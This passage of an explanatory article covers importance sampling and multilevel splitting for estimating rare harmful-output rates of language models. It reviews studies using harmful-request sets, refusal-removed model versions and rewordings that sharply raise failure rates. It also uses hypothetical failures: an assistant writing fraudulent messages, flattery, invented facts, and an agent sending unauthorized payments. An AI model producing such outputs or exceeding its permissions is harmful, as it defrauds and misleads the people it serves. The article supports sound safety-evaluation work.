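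That average also involves a distribution nobody can sample, so the method estimates it by importance sampling. The evaluators draw a pilot batch from some initial proposal, weight the failures, and choose the settings that maximize

Σ w(x) h(x) log Q(x)

where w(x) is the weight from the pilot batch and Q is the candidate proposal. In other words, they choose the settings under which the weighted failures would have been most probable. They can then draw a new batch and repeat the process.

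If the pilot batch contains no failures, the sum is zero for every candidate, so the method cannot choose between them. When failure means exceeding a threshold on a numerical score, Owen describes a standard remedy, which is to lower the threshold until some draws exceed it and raise it again in later rounds. For a judge that only answers yes or no, evaluators would need some other measure of how close a response came to failing.

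The failures in the pilot batch can also be unrepresentative. Owen applied the method to two independent quantities, each following a standard bell curve, to estimate the probability that the larger would exceed 6. Each quantity is equally likely to exceed 6. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws each, the proposal moved towards large values of one quantity but not the other, so the estimate was about half the true probability. The method worked well when he estimated the probability that both quantities would exceed 6, which can happen in only one way.

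### When the proposal misses a route

The same thing can happen with the prompt from the bank-fraud evaluation. Suppose its failures occur by two routes. In route A, with probability 0.00007, the assistant agrees at once and writes the fraudulent message. In route B, with probability 0.00003, it begins with a warning and then writes the message anyway. The evaluators build a proposal that objects much less often. It raises the probability of route A to 0.2 but also gives fewer warnings, so the probability of route B falls to 0.000001.

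Route B has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of appearing at all in 400 draws. The evaluators can expect 80 failures by route A, each with a weight of 0.00035, which gives an estimate of 0.00007, 30% below the true rate of 0.0001. The estimate's apparent relative error is 10%, the same as for the good proposal, and its 95% confidence interval, from about 0.000056 to 0.000084, excludes the true rate.

If route B does appear, the error is much larger. One such failure has a weight of 0.00003/0.000001 = 30, so it adds 30/400 to the estimate, raising it to 7.5%, which is 750 times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased because the rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average, but any single run is unlikely to come close to the true rate.

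This proposal fails 2,000 times as often as the target model, but it is less efficient than naive sampling. The error formula implies that it would need about nine million draws for a relative error of 10%, while naive sampling would need one million.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that this can happen even with proposals derived from large deviations theory, which identifies the most likely way for a rare event to occur. In some of their examples the variance increased as the event became rarer, and in others it was infinite. In all of them, the event could occur in more than one way. For each example, Glasserman and Wang found an efficient alternative that gave explicit weight to the less likely ways.

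Language models are likely to have this problem because the same harmful content can appear in many different texts. Yang and colleagues warn that training a proposal to fail more often can concentrate it on the failures that are easiest to find and make other failures rarer, including some that have never appeared in a batch. A proposal's high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that it is good.

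### Why the usual checks don't reveal it

The most common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²

which equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. It can be a useful warning. Owen estimated the probability that a software project with ten tasks would take more than 70 days, using a proposal that made every task four times as long on average. From 10,000 draws he got an effective sample size of 4.9, with 43% of the total weight on one draw. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and increased the number of draws to 200,000. This gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 1%.

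The effective sample size for that second run was 7,470, but by Owen's figures the run was as precise as about 240 million naive draws. The formula can't reflect this because it ignores the quantity that the user wants to estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) lists this among several defects. The formula can never exceed n, although good proposals are often worth far more than n naive draws. It also never falls below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance.

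For a missed route, the more serious defect is that the formula uses only the weights of responses the evaluators have drawn. In the bank-fraud example, a typical batch contains about 80 failures by route A, all with the same weight, so the effective sample size for those failures is 80 out of 80. If one failure by route B appears, the effective sample size drops to 1. The check therefore works only in the 1 run in 2,500 where a route B failure appears and the evaluators can already see that something is wrong.

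Evaluators sometimes check that the weights in their batch, including those of harmless responses, average close to 1, because the weights of all possible responses average exactly 1 under the proposal. But missing route B lowers the expected average by only 0.00003, which is far too little for this check to detect.

The estimated variance is no more reliable. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however bad the proposal is. This sample size depends only on the tolerance. Their bound on it is astronomically large, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle. They also give a practical example in which the estimated error stayed fairly small while the actual error did not.

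They suggest checking the largest weight's expected share of the total instead, but give a case where this check also fails. The proposal samples uniformly from N values, while the target distribution puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until that value is sampled, all the weights are equal and the check does not reveal the problem. Route B has the same problem on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues write that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

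### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also found that, for a rare event, the required number of draws is roughly e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the actual proposal from the ideal one. With far fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low. In the original example, where the proposal raised all failures evenly to a combined rate of 0.2, e^KL is 5, compared with 10,000 for naive sampling.

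These figures are roughly the numbers of draws at which failures begin to appear, and a precise estimate takes many more. They are useful for comparing proposals but not for setting a budget. Owen calculated that one of the theorems guarantees 95% confidence only with about 6.5 trillion times e^KL draws.

The result also shows why long responses are difficult. A response's weight is the product of a ratio for each token, so small differences between the proposal and the target model accumulate. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with coins. If the target coin lands heads 70% of the time and the proposal is a fair coin, e^KL is about 3,700 for 100 tosses. For 200 tosses it is the square of that, about 14 million.

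The rule applies only if log(Q*(x)/Q(x)) is about the same for most failures, which isn't the case when the proposal misses a route. For the proposal that suppresses route B, e^KL is only about 106, so 400 draws would appear to be enough. But KL averages the log ratio over all of the target model's failures, and Q*(x)/Q(x) is 3.5 for 70% of them and 300,000 for the other 30%.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the rule with an exact condition. As the problem gets harder and the number of draws, n, grows, the estimate converges on the true rate if and only if the ratio Q*(x)/Q(x), for failures drawn from the target model, becomes negligible compared with n. In the example, 30% of failures have a ratio 750 times as large as n, so the condition is far from met. Beh and colleagues also proved that the proposal's failure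 rate is at least 1/e^KL. A proposal close to the ideal must therefore produce failures fairly often, but a high failure rate doesn't show that a proposal is close to the ideal.

None of these calculations can be used as a check in practice, because they require knowing how the target model's failures are distributed. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and expect estimating the divergence from the draws to have the same weakness as estimating the variance.

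### Mixing in the target model

The standard protection against large weights is a defensive mixture, which Hesterberg proposed. For each response, the evaluators draw from the unaltered target model with probability λ and from the proposal otherwise. Whichever model produced the response, they calculate its weight from the combined distribution:

weight = P(x)/[λP(x) + (1 − λ)Q(x)] ≤ 1/λ

With λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10. Hesterberg generally uses values between 0.1 and 0.5, with smaller ones for estimating small probabilities accurately. The variance can't be much more than 1/λ times that of naive sampling. If the proposal was already good, this protection adds little error. With 400 draws in the original example, it would raise the relative error from 10% to 10.7%.

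A defensive mixture is much less help in finding a missed route. With λ = 0.1, the probability of drawing route B rises from 1 to 3.9 in a million, and its weight falls from 30 to 7.7. The chance of seeing it in 400 draws is still 1 in 640. In the other 639 of every 640 runs, the evaluators get the same estimate as before, 30% too low with a small apparent error. They would need about 770,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing route B at least once.

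The cap of 10 also depends on mixing whole responses. Angell and colleagues mix token by token, blending the two models' probabilities for each next token. If the target model's share of the blend is α, the ratio for one token can't exceed 1/α, but the ratios multiply over the response, so the cap for T tokens is (1/α)^T. With α = 0.1, the cap is ten billion after ten tokens. Even with α = 0.9, it is about 38,000 after a hundred. Actual weights will usually be far below these caps, but caps this high give almost no protection against very large weights. Switching back to the target model after a few tokens helps more, because every later token has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

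### Adding a proposal for each known route

If the evaluators know about route B, they can build a second proposal that raises its probability and include both proposals in the mixture. The table compares the options, assuming the second proposal raises route B's probability to 0.2 and makes route A very rare.

| Where the responses come from | Probability of route A | Probability of route B | Draws for 10% relative error |
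|---|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0.00007 | 0.00003 | 1 million |
| Proposal for A only | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 9 million |
| 90% proposal for A, 10% target model | 0.18 | 0.0000039 | 2.3 million |
| 45% proposal for A, 45% proposal for B, 10% target model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 540 |

Evaluators don't need to know which proposal is best. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, combined mixtures with a regression that uses the known total probability of each proposal to reduce the error. With the best regression coefficients, the variance is no greater than that from using the best proposal alone with only its share of the draws. So if a proposal supplies 45% of the draws, the variance is at most about 2.2 times what it would be if that proposal supplied them all. Equal shares give the best guarantee when nothing is known about the proposals, but He and Owen (2014), in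 *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, consider equal shares too conservative when there are many proposals, and calculate better shares. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, also used mixtures to restore efficiency in problems like those of Glasserman and Wang.

Mixtures work well in engineering partly because engineers can often list the ways a system might fail. Owen mentions an electrical grid with about 5,000 such ways. But he notes that a mixture covers only the failure mechanisms "that we know of", and nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Naive sampling can find an unknown route without a list, but a 95% chance of seeing route B would require about 100,000 queries, the evaluators' entire budget for all 1,000 prompts.

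## How well has importance sampling worked on language models?

Evaluators can tell whether a proposal has missed a route to failure only if they know the true failure rate from another source. They usually don't for rare behaviours, so results on language models are only as convincing as the reference rates used to check them.

The experiments also differ in what they treat as random. A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt causes it only once in many tries. To study rare prompts, researchers alter the distribution of prompts and estimate something like the population failure rate, whereas for rare responses they keep the prompt fixed, alter the model and estimate the per-prompt failure rate.

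### Rare prompts

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton built a benchmark for rare prompts at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested tiny models with one, two or four layers. The models always produced the most likely next token, so the prompt determined the answer. Random prompts came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or sequences of common English words. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt from a given distribution would make the model produce a particular token. Each distribution had 256 of these target tokens, with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

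The reference rates came from about 4 billion ordinary samples per distribution. That is enough to measure the more common tokens accurately, but a token with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. The methods under test could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that budget, naive sampling has a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million token at least once.

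ARC compared two kinds of importance sampling. The first treats each prompt position separately and samples a token more often there if it tends to raise the model's score for the target token. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, favouring those with a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first method worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to such combinations.

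Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation. That method fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region where the model would output the target token. It doesn't search for prompts that produce the token. The better of its two versions splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines the parts from n prompts into n² artificial cases. The simpler version did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

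These rankings show which methods' estimates carry the most information about the true rates, but not which estimates an evaluator could report without adjustment. The scoring rule would have given an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so ARC first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula containing three fitted constants. That adjustment removes any constant factor by which a method is wrong, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low could score as well as one that was right.

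ARC remains more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces one particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would always estimate the probability of that hash as zero, even though anyone can estimate it by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaved only when it saw a secret password would pose a similar problem.

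Later researchers have used the same setting. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (2026) modifies the random walk, and Parulekar and Liu replace importance sampling with splitting. But the benchmark is far from a safety evaluation. Its prompts are mostly gibberish because each token is drawn independently, and ARC points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it.

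### Rare responses to ordinary requests

Angell and colleagues studied whole responses to realistic requests. They gave five open-weight models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without adding any attack. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as a failure.

They first counted how many requests produced a failure in one greedy answer, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and how many produced at least one failure in 10,000 random samples.

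| Target model | Requests that failed, one greedy answer | Requests that failed, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B also went from failing on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of samples to failing on more after about 1,000 samples.

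With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could greatly inflate the failure rate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as failing for a model that never failed. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge did better than this, because only 17.9% of requests were marked as failing. That implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 responses, if false alarms are equally likely on every request. The false alarm rate could still be higher for models whose refusals read differently.

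Angell and colleagues build a proposal by shifting the target model's activations so that it refuses less often. They tune the proposal by the cross-entropy method, using a pilot batch that comes from many randomly chosen settings and covers only 10% of the requests. They then use the single best setting for all 313 requests. This takes little compute because nobody has to train a model or tune a proposal for each request, but a setting that works for most requests may work badly for some.

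For each request, they drew 1,000 responses from the proposal and compared the estimate with a reference from 10,000 naive samples. Most estimates were close to the reference. Across their experiments, they report that importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for rates of around 1 in 10,000, where it used only 500 draws. For every model, the tuned setting gave a smaller mean squared error than any other shift they tried.

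They found a similar pattern for two less dramatic failures, flattering the user and inventing facts. In tests on two models with 20 prompts per behaviour, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

### How far the accuracy check reaches

The smallest nonzero rate that 10,000 samples can give is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in the reference run from the accuracy comparison. Judging by the shares in the table, this removed about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, nearly three-quarters for Phi-4 and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B, which would leave about 56 requests for Olmo-3-7B. The experiment therefore doesn't check the estimates for the excluded requests, which are the safest and the ones for which naive sampling is least practical.

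Even for the requests that remained, the reference rates are imprecise when failures are rare. A request that failed once in 10,000 tries has a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise in a footnote, which gives the interval for a reference rate of 1 in 1,000 as 4.8 in 10,000 to 1.8 in 10,000. The upper limit is a misprint and should be 1.8 in 1,000.

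Leaving out the zeros also makes the remaining references too high on average. Suppose a request has a true rate of 1 in 100,000. It has about a 10% chance of failing in the reference run, and if it fails once, its reference is 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. A correct importance sampling estimate would then appear ten times too low. An estimate from a proposal that had missed most of the routes to failure would look the same, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish the two.

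The reported gain, a factor of 10 to 20, depends partly on how Angell and colleagues treat estimates of zero. They measure error on a logarithmic scale, and zero has no logarithm, so they replace any estimate below 1 in a million with 1 in a million. If a request has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 500 naive samples contains no failures 61% of the time, and each of those results counts as an error of three orders of magnitude. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, each would have counted as an error of one order of magnitude. Importance sampling would probably still have been more accurate, since its estimates are seldom exactly zero.

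The experiment therefore supports using importance sampling to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 or higher, though estimates at the low end are accurate only to within a factor of a few. This range is useful because it includes the population rate in the bank-fraud example.

### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues also tested how much a request's failure rate depends on its exact wording. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, and it refused to reword the other four. None of the rewordings was meant as an attack, but they often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 in 10 million for the original to 28% for the worst rewording.

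The worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, so this result needed a separate check. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 naive samples for each original and for its worst rewording, and these confirmed the high rates. The share of requests with at least one failure rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

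The low rates have no such support. One original request has an estimated rate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, more than seven orders of magnitude below the smallest rate the reference runs could show. The estimate might be correct, but it would also be very small if the proposal had missed the main way the model fails on that request. Evaluators could safely report only that the request produced no failures in 10,000 tries, which puts its rate below about 3 in 10,000.

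This sensitivity to wording strengthens the case for testing more prompts. Importance sampling can measure the rate for one wording precisely, but a sentence with the same meaning may have a rate a thousand times higher or lower. Importance sampling may be more useful for finding the wordings with the highest rates, so that evaluators can then confirm those rates by naive sampling, as Angell and colleagues did.

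They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst rate among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because the split was random. Rewordings of the same request nearly always fell on both sides, so the forecasts were never tested on an unfamiliar kind of request.

### Stand-ins with known rates

Yang and colleagues gave up realism to check much smaller probabilities. They argue that precise reference rates for judged harms would take a prohibitive amount of computing, so they chose 319 events that resemble harmful behaviour only in being rare and in happening in many different ways. The target models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion, and they generated 10 to 50 tokens each time.

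In 246 of the events, a particular token appears somewhere in the output. The rate of such an event can be measured without waiting for the token. At each step of an ordinary output, the model assigns the token some probability of coming next. Adding up these probabilities, and stopping once the token has appeared, gives a number for each output:

Σ P(token comes next at step t), over all steps before the token first appears

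The average of this number over many outputs equals the event's probability, because each term is the chance that the token first appears at that step. Even an output without the token therefore contributes information. Yang and colleagues used about a million outputs to estimate the rate of their rarest event, 1.08 in a billion, with a relative error of 1.3%. Counting appearances would have taken about five trillion outputs to reach the same precision.

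Ten more events require three particular tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order. In the remaining 63, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each token flags the output as profane. These 63 are the closest to a real safety test, but the rarest has a rate of about 6 in 100,000. Its reference value was estimated by plain counting and has a relative error of 18%. No event was a harmful behaviour of the kind a red-teaming judge would look for, and all the evidence at 1 in a billion comes from single-token events.

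Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a proposal by changing the model's weights:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal, which starts as a copy of the target model.
2. Adjust the weights to raise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For a single token, it is the average log probability of that token at each step.
3. At the same time, penalize the proposal for moving away from the target model, and increase the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven.
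4. Repeat for 300 rounds, then draw fresh outputs from the finished proposal and apply the usual importance weights.

Importance sampling worked very well for single tokens. For ten GPT-2 events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token outputs, it typically needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repeated estimates. Naive sampling needed 92 million. Including training, importance sampling took 37 minutes on one processor instead of about 25 days, a 949-fold speedup. The average speedup stayed above 800-fold at every plotted level of accuracy, down to a factor of about three, and for all three output lengths.

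A factor of ten is a loose standard. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, any estimate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 would pass. Naive sampling meets the standard with about 3/p samples, where p is the true rate, because that many samples give a 95% chance of the event occurring at least once. But the main alternative at these rates is an estimate of zero, so even a rough estimate is an improvement.

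For the 60 GPT-2 events with rates below 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates made with only 128 draws after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. The 95th-percentile error averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues chose this measure because the usual one, relative mean squared error, can hide serious underestimates. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times the true value has a squared relative error of 81. In one of their tests, the token with the worst estimates, nearly all far too low, appeared to show the largest improvement over naive sampling. A proposal that misses routes to failure also produces mostly low estimates, so evaluators comparing methods by mean squared error could pick the one that understates the risk most.

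### When training a proposal pays

The gains were smaller for events that needed several tokens. The table shows the results for three tokens appearing in a fixed order in ten-token outputs from GPT-2, with the same standard of accuracy. A gain below 1 means the method used more computing than naive sampling.

| True rate | Naive samples needed | Draws needed after training | Gain in samples | Gain in computing, with training |
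|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.02 times |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 times | 0.4 times |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 times | 8 times |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, as in the bank-fraud example, training the proposal took more computing than it saved. When the three tokens could come in any order, the proposal had to cover every order, and the largest gains fell to 196-fold in samples and 11-fold in computing.

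Training one proposal takes 38,400 draws. By Yang and colleagues' timings, this takes about as long as drawing 46,000 ordinary samples from GPT-2 or 54,000 from Gemma-2. They train a separate proposal for each event and keep the prompt fixed. The evaluators with 1,000 bank-fraud prompts and 100,000 queries could train proposals for only two of those prompts.

Choosing a surrogate is a further obstacle. For a single token the choice is obvious, and in these tests the surrogate matched the event almost perfectly. Nobody has an equally good surrogate for "contains a usable fraudulent message". Yang and colleagues suggest scoring some condition that every failure must meet, such as an agent issuing a delete command when the failure is an unauthorized deletion. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse than one that is too broad, because it can miss whole routes to the failure, while a broad one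 wastes draws on harmless outputs. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues applied a proposal trained for one token to events that required additional tokens or allowed alternatives. The error grew as the event became narrower or broader than the surrogate.

In another comparison, Yang and colleagues also had a good surrogate, but the method they tested still missed the rarest events. The method comes from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which studies rare outputs without training a proposal. It repeatedly cuts an output at a random point, regenerates the rest, and favours versions with higher scores. Yang and colleagues ran it on five single-token events, using their own surrogate as the score and allowing slightly more computing than for their own method. It estimated a rate of 6.2 in 10,000 accurately and one of 1.1 in 100,000 roughly,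 but never produced the three rarer tokens. They used one schedule for every event, so careful tuning might have helped. The standard convergence checks can look satisfactory even when a run never produces the target token, much as the effective sample size does when a proposal has missed a route.

### Blending a safe and an unsafe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the target model, such as one from before safety training. Logit path extrapolation, a 2026 method, uses this version without calculating importance weights. It blends the two models by taking a weighted average of their logits, the scores that determine the next-token probabilities. The target model's share of the average is α, so α = 1 is the target model and α = 0 is the less safe version.

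1. Starting near the target model, move towards the unsafe version in steps of 0.05 and sample ten responses at each step, until at least half are failures.
2. Move back towards the target model, sampling up to 100 responses at each step, until a step produces no failures.
3. Plot the logarithm of the failure rate against α, fit a straight line, and read off its value at α = 1.

The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and on a version of it with refusals removed. The task was to identify which HarmBench requests that had produced no failure in 100 tries would produce at least one in 100,000. These are hidden failures, as defined above. The method ranked the requests as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling did.

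Two details limit what that result means in practice. Generating a blended response requires running both models, so the saving in computing is about half the saving in responses. The importance sampling in the comparison also used the unsafe version itself as the proposal, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues added to bring their proposal closer to the target model.

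The test also measured only how well the method ranked requests. Estimates that were all a hundred times too low would have received the same score, so the factor of 30 applies to finding hidden failures, not to measuring their rates.

The developers say that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere. There is reason to expect it to fail when the unsafe version lacks some of the ways the target model produces the behaviour. Suppose the target model insults users with one word once in a million responses and with another word once in 100,000, while the unsafe version uses only the rarer word. As α moves towards the unsafe version, the blends produce more of that word and no more of the other. Extending the line back to the target model therefore gives an estimate of 1 in a million, although the true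 rate is eleven times higher. This is the missed-route problem again, but here the estimate isn't even guaranteed to be right on average.

### How the methods compare

The table lists what each method needs and how extensively it has been tested. "Rarest rate checked" is the lowest rate for which the researchers had an independent reference.

| Method | Access to the target model | Rarest rate checked | Largest model tested | Cost of preparation |
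|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: altered prompts | Weights | 1 in a billion, for one token from random prompts | Four layers | Part of a budget of 65,000 runs for each token |
| Angell and colleagues: shifted activations | Weights | 1 in 10,000, for judged harms | 14 billion parameters | One pilot on 10% of prompts |
| Yang and colleagues: trained weights | Weights | 1 in a billion for single tokens, 6 in 100,000 for profanity | 2.6 billion parameters | 38,400 draws for each event |
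| Logit path extrapolation | Next-token scores, plus an unsafe version | 1 in 100,000, as a ranking only | 4 billion parameters | An existing unsafe version, then a search for each prompt |

No method has produced a verified rate below 1 in 10,000 for a judged harm, and all the tests used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. An outside evaluator who sees only text can't use any of these methods.

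For evaluators who have the weights, shifting activations is the most practical option at rates like those in the bank-fraud example. At 500 draws per prompt, the budget would cover only 200 of the 1,000 prompts, but estimating the population rate doesn't require a precise figure for each prompt. Suppose the evaluators draw 100 responses to every prompt from a proposal that raises the failure rate of each of the 51 dangerous prompts to 20%. If the proposal raises all their failures evenly, the relative error for the list falls from 31% with naive sampling to about 10%. If it raises them unevenly enough to make U equal to 1 in the earlier error formula, the relative error is about 15%, which naive sampling would need four times as many queries to match. These figures exclude the pilot and assume that the proposal misses no important route.

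A proposal is also built for one definition of failure. If the company later decides to count vague advice on fraud as well, the old proposal may rarely produce it, and the evaluators would have to build and check another. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid proposals by sampling only from the target model. They shift queries towards the unfinished responses that look most likely to end in failure.

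## How does multilevel splitting reach rare failures step by step?

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability by breaking it into several larger ones and multiplying them together. Evaluators sample only from the target model, so they don't need a proposal distribution or importance weights. They do need a score function that measures how close an unfinished or harmless case is to a failure. The idea goes back to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission. Structural engineers use a version called subset simulation, and the weighted ensemble method of Liu, Didier and colleagues is closely related.

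Suppose the company in the bank-fraud example also wants to use its assistant as an agent that answers customers' emails and has access to the payment system. A failure is a run in which the agent sends a payment that nobody authorized. Unknown to the evaluators, this happens in 1 run in 100,000. They score each run by the furthest of these stages it reaches:

1. The agent opens the payment system although the task doesn't call for it.
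2. It looks up an account that has nothing to do with the task.
3. It starts a payment from that account.
4. It fills in an amount and a recipient.
5. It sends the payment.

If a tenth of all runs reach stage 1, and a tenth of the runs at each stage go on to the next, the failure rate is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. More generally, let S be the highest score in a run and let L_1 to L_K be rising levels of the score, the last of which is failure itself. Then

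P(failure) = P(S ≥ L_1) × P(S ≥ L_2 given S ≥ L_1) × … × P(S ≥ L_K given S ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest number of runs:

1. Start 1,000 runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Discard the runs that never reached the first level. The share that remains, about 100 in 1,000, estimates the first factor.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 runs again.
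4. Refresh each copy by keeping it up to the moment it first reached the level and having the target model generate the rest again.
5. Repeat with the next level until the last one, then multiply the shares.

By the formula for naive sampling, each share has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%. If the samples are independent, the squares of these errors roughly add up:

relative error = √(5 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) = √0.045 ≈ 21%

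The whole procedure takes 5,000 runs. Naive sampling would need 2.2 million for the same precision, and 5,000 naive runs would have a 5% chance of producing even one failure. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds one level to splitting but multiplies the number of runs naive sampling needs by ten.

| Failure rate | Levels of 0.1 | Samples for 21% error, splitting | Samples for 21% error, naive |
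|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 1,800 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 3,200 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 | 9,800 | 220 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 16,200 | 22 billion |

The exact spacing of the levels matters little. With the same 5,000 runs, the error would be about 20% if a fifth of runs passed each level, 23% if half did, and 35% if only one in a hundred did.

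Evaluators rarely know beforehand which scores a tenth of runs will reach. In adaptive splitting, they sort each batch by score and set the next level at the score that the top tenth exceed. This fixes every factor except the last at 0.1, and the uncertainty is in how many levels it takes to reach a failure.

### What refreshing costs

The figures in the table are the best case, because copies of the same survivor are not independent. Without refreshing, the 1,000 runs after the first level would be only 100 different runs, each repeated about ten times. The next level would leave about 10 different runs, and the level after that would leave a single run, which could never get closer to a failure.

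Regenerating the rest of a run refreshes it with little compute. An image or a prompt has no later part to regenerate, so the usual method is a Markov chain, which makes many small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that takes the score below the current level, and it accepts or rejects the others at rates that keep the samples faithful to the original distribution. Each attempted change requires another evaluation of the model.

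*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to neural networks other than language models. One experiment tested 500 safety properties of a small network that predicted whether two cars would collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, while naive sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took about three seconds and a naive run about three minutes.

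These runs used 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 changes to each sample, which was feasible because the network was tiny. If every copy in the payment example needed 1,000 queries to refresh, the four rounds of refreshing would take 4 million queries, more than naive sampling needs. Evaluators should therefore compare methods by total queries rather than samples per level.

If failures are impossible, adaptive levels keep getting closer to a failure without ever reaching one. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the procedure once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. For a language model, it would be safer to report that the estimate fell below the minimum, because a poor score function can produce the same outcome even when failures do occur.

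### Restarting an agent's run

Splitting works well for agents because evaluators can restart a run from a saved state. The saved state has to include the conversation so far and everything the agent can affect, such as files, databases and the balance of a simulated account. The evaluators restore it, let the target model continue with fresh randomness, and count the continuations that reach the next level. The target model generates every continuation, so the evaluators don't have to calculate how probable each one was.

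An outside evaluator who sees only text could do this if the company running the model lets them continue from a saved transcript. Restarting in the middle of a response is harder, because the evaluator must be able to supply the response's opening words. If the transcript leaves out hidden reasoning, the agent would also restart in a slightly different state. The test needs a simulated environment, because nobody can restore a live website or another person's inbox.

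*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this to simulated cars. The score measures how close a simulated drive comes to breaking a formally stated traffic rule. The procedure discards the drives that stay too far from a violation and picks from the remaining drives at random. It copies each chosen drive up to the first time step at which it crossed the level, then simulates the rest of that drive again.

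There seems to be no published trial of multilevel splitting on language-model agents. In the nearest test, Yang and colleagues applied a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, to ordinary text. This method repeatedly drops low-scoring unfinished outputs and copies high-scoring ones. To score an unfinished output, they sampled 20 short continuations of it and averaged the log probability of the target token at each step. For ten tokens with rates between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average only 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. Repeated copying left most outputs sharing a few high-scoring openings.

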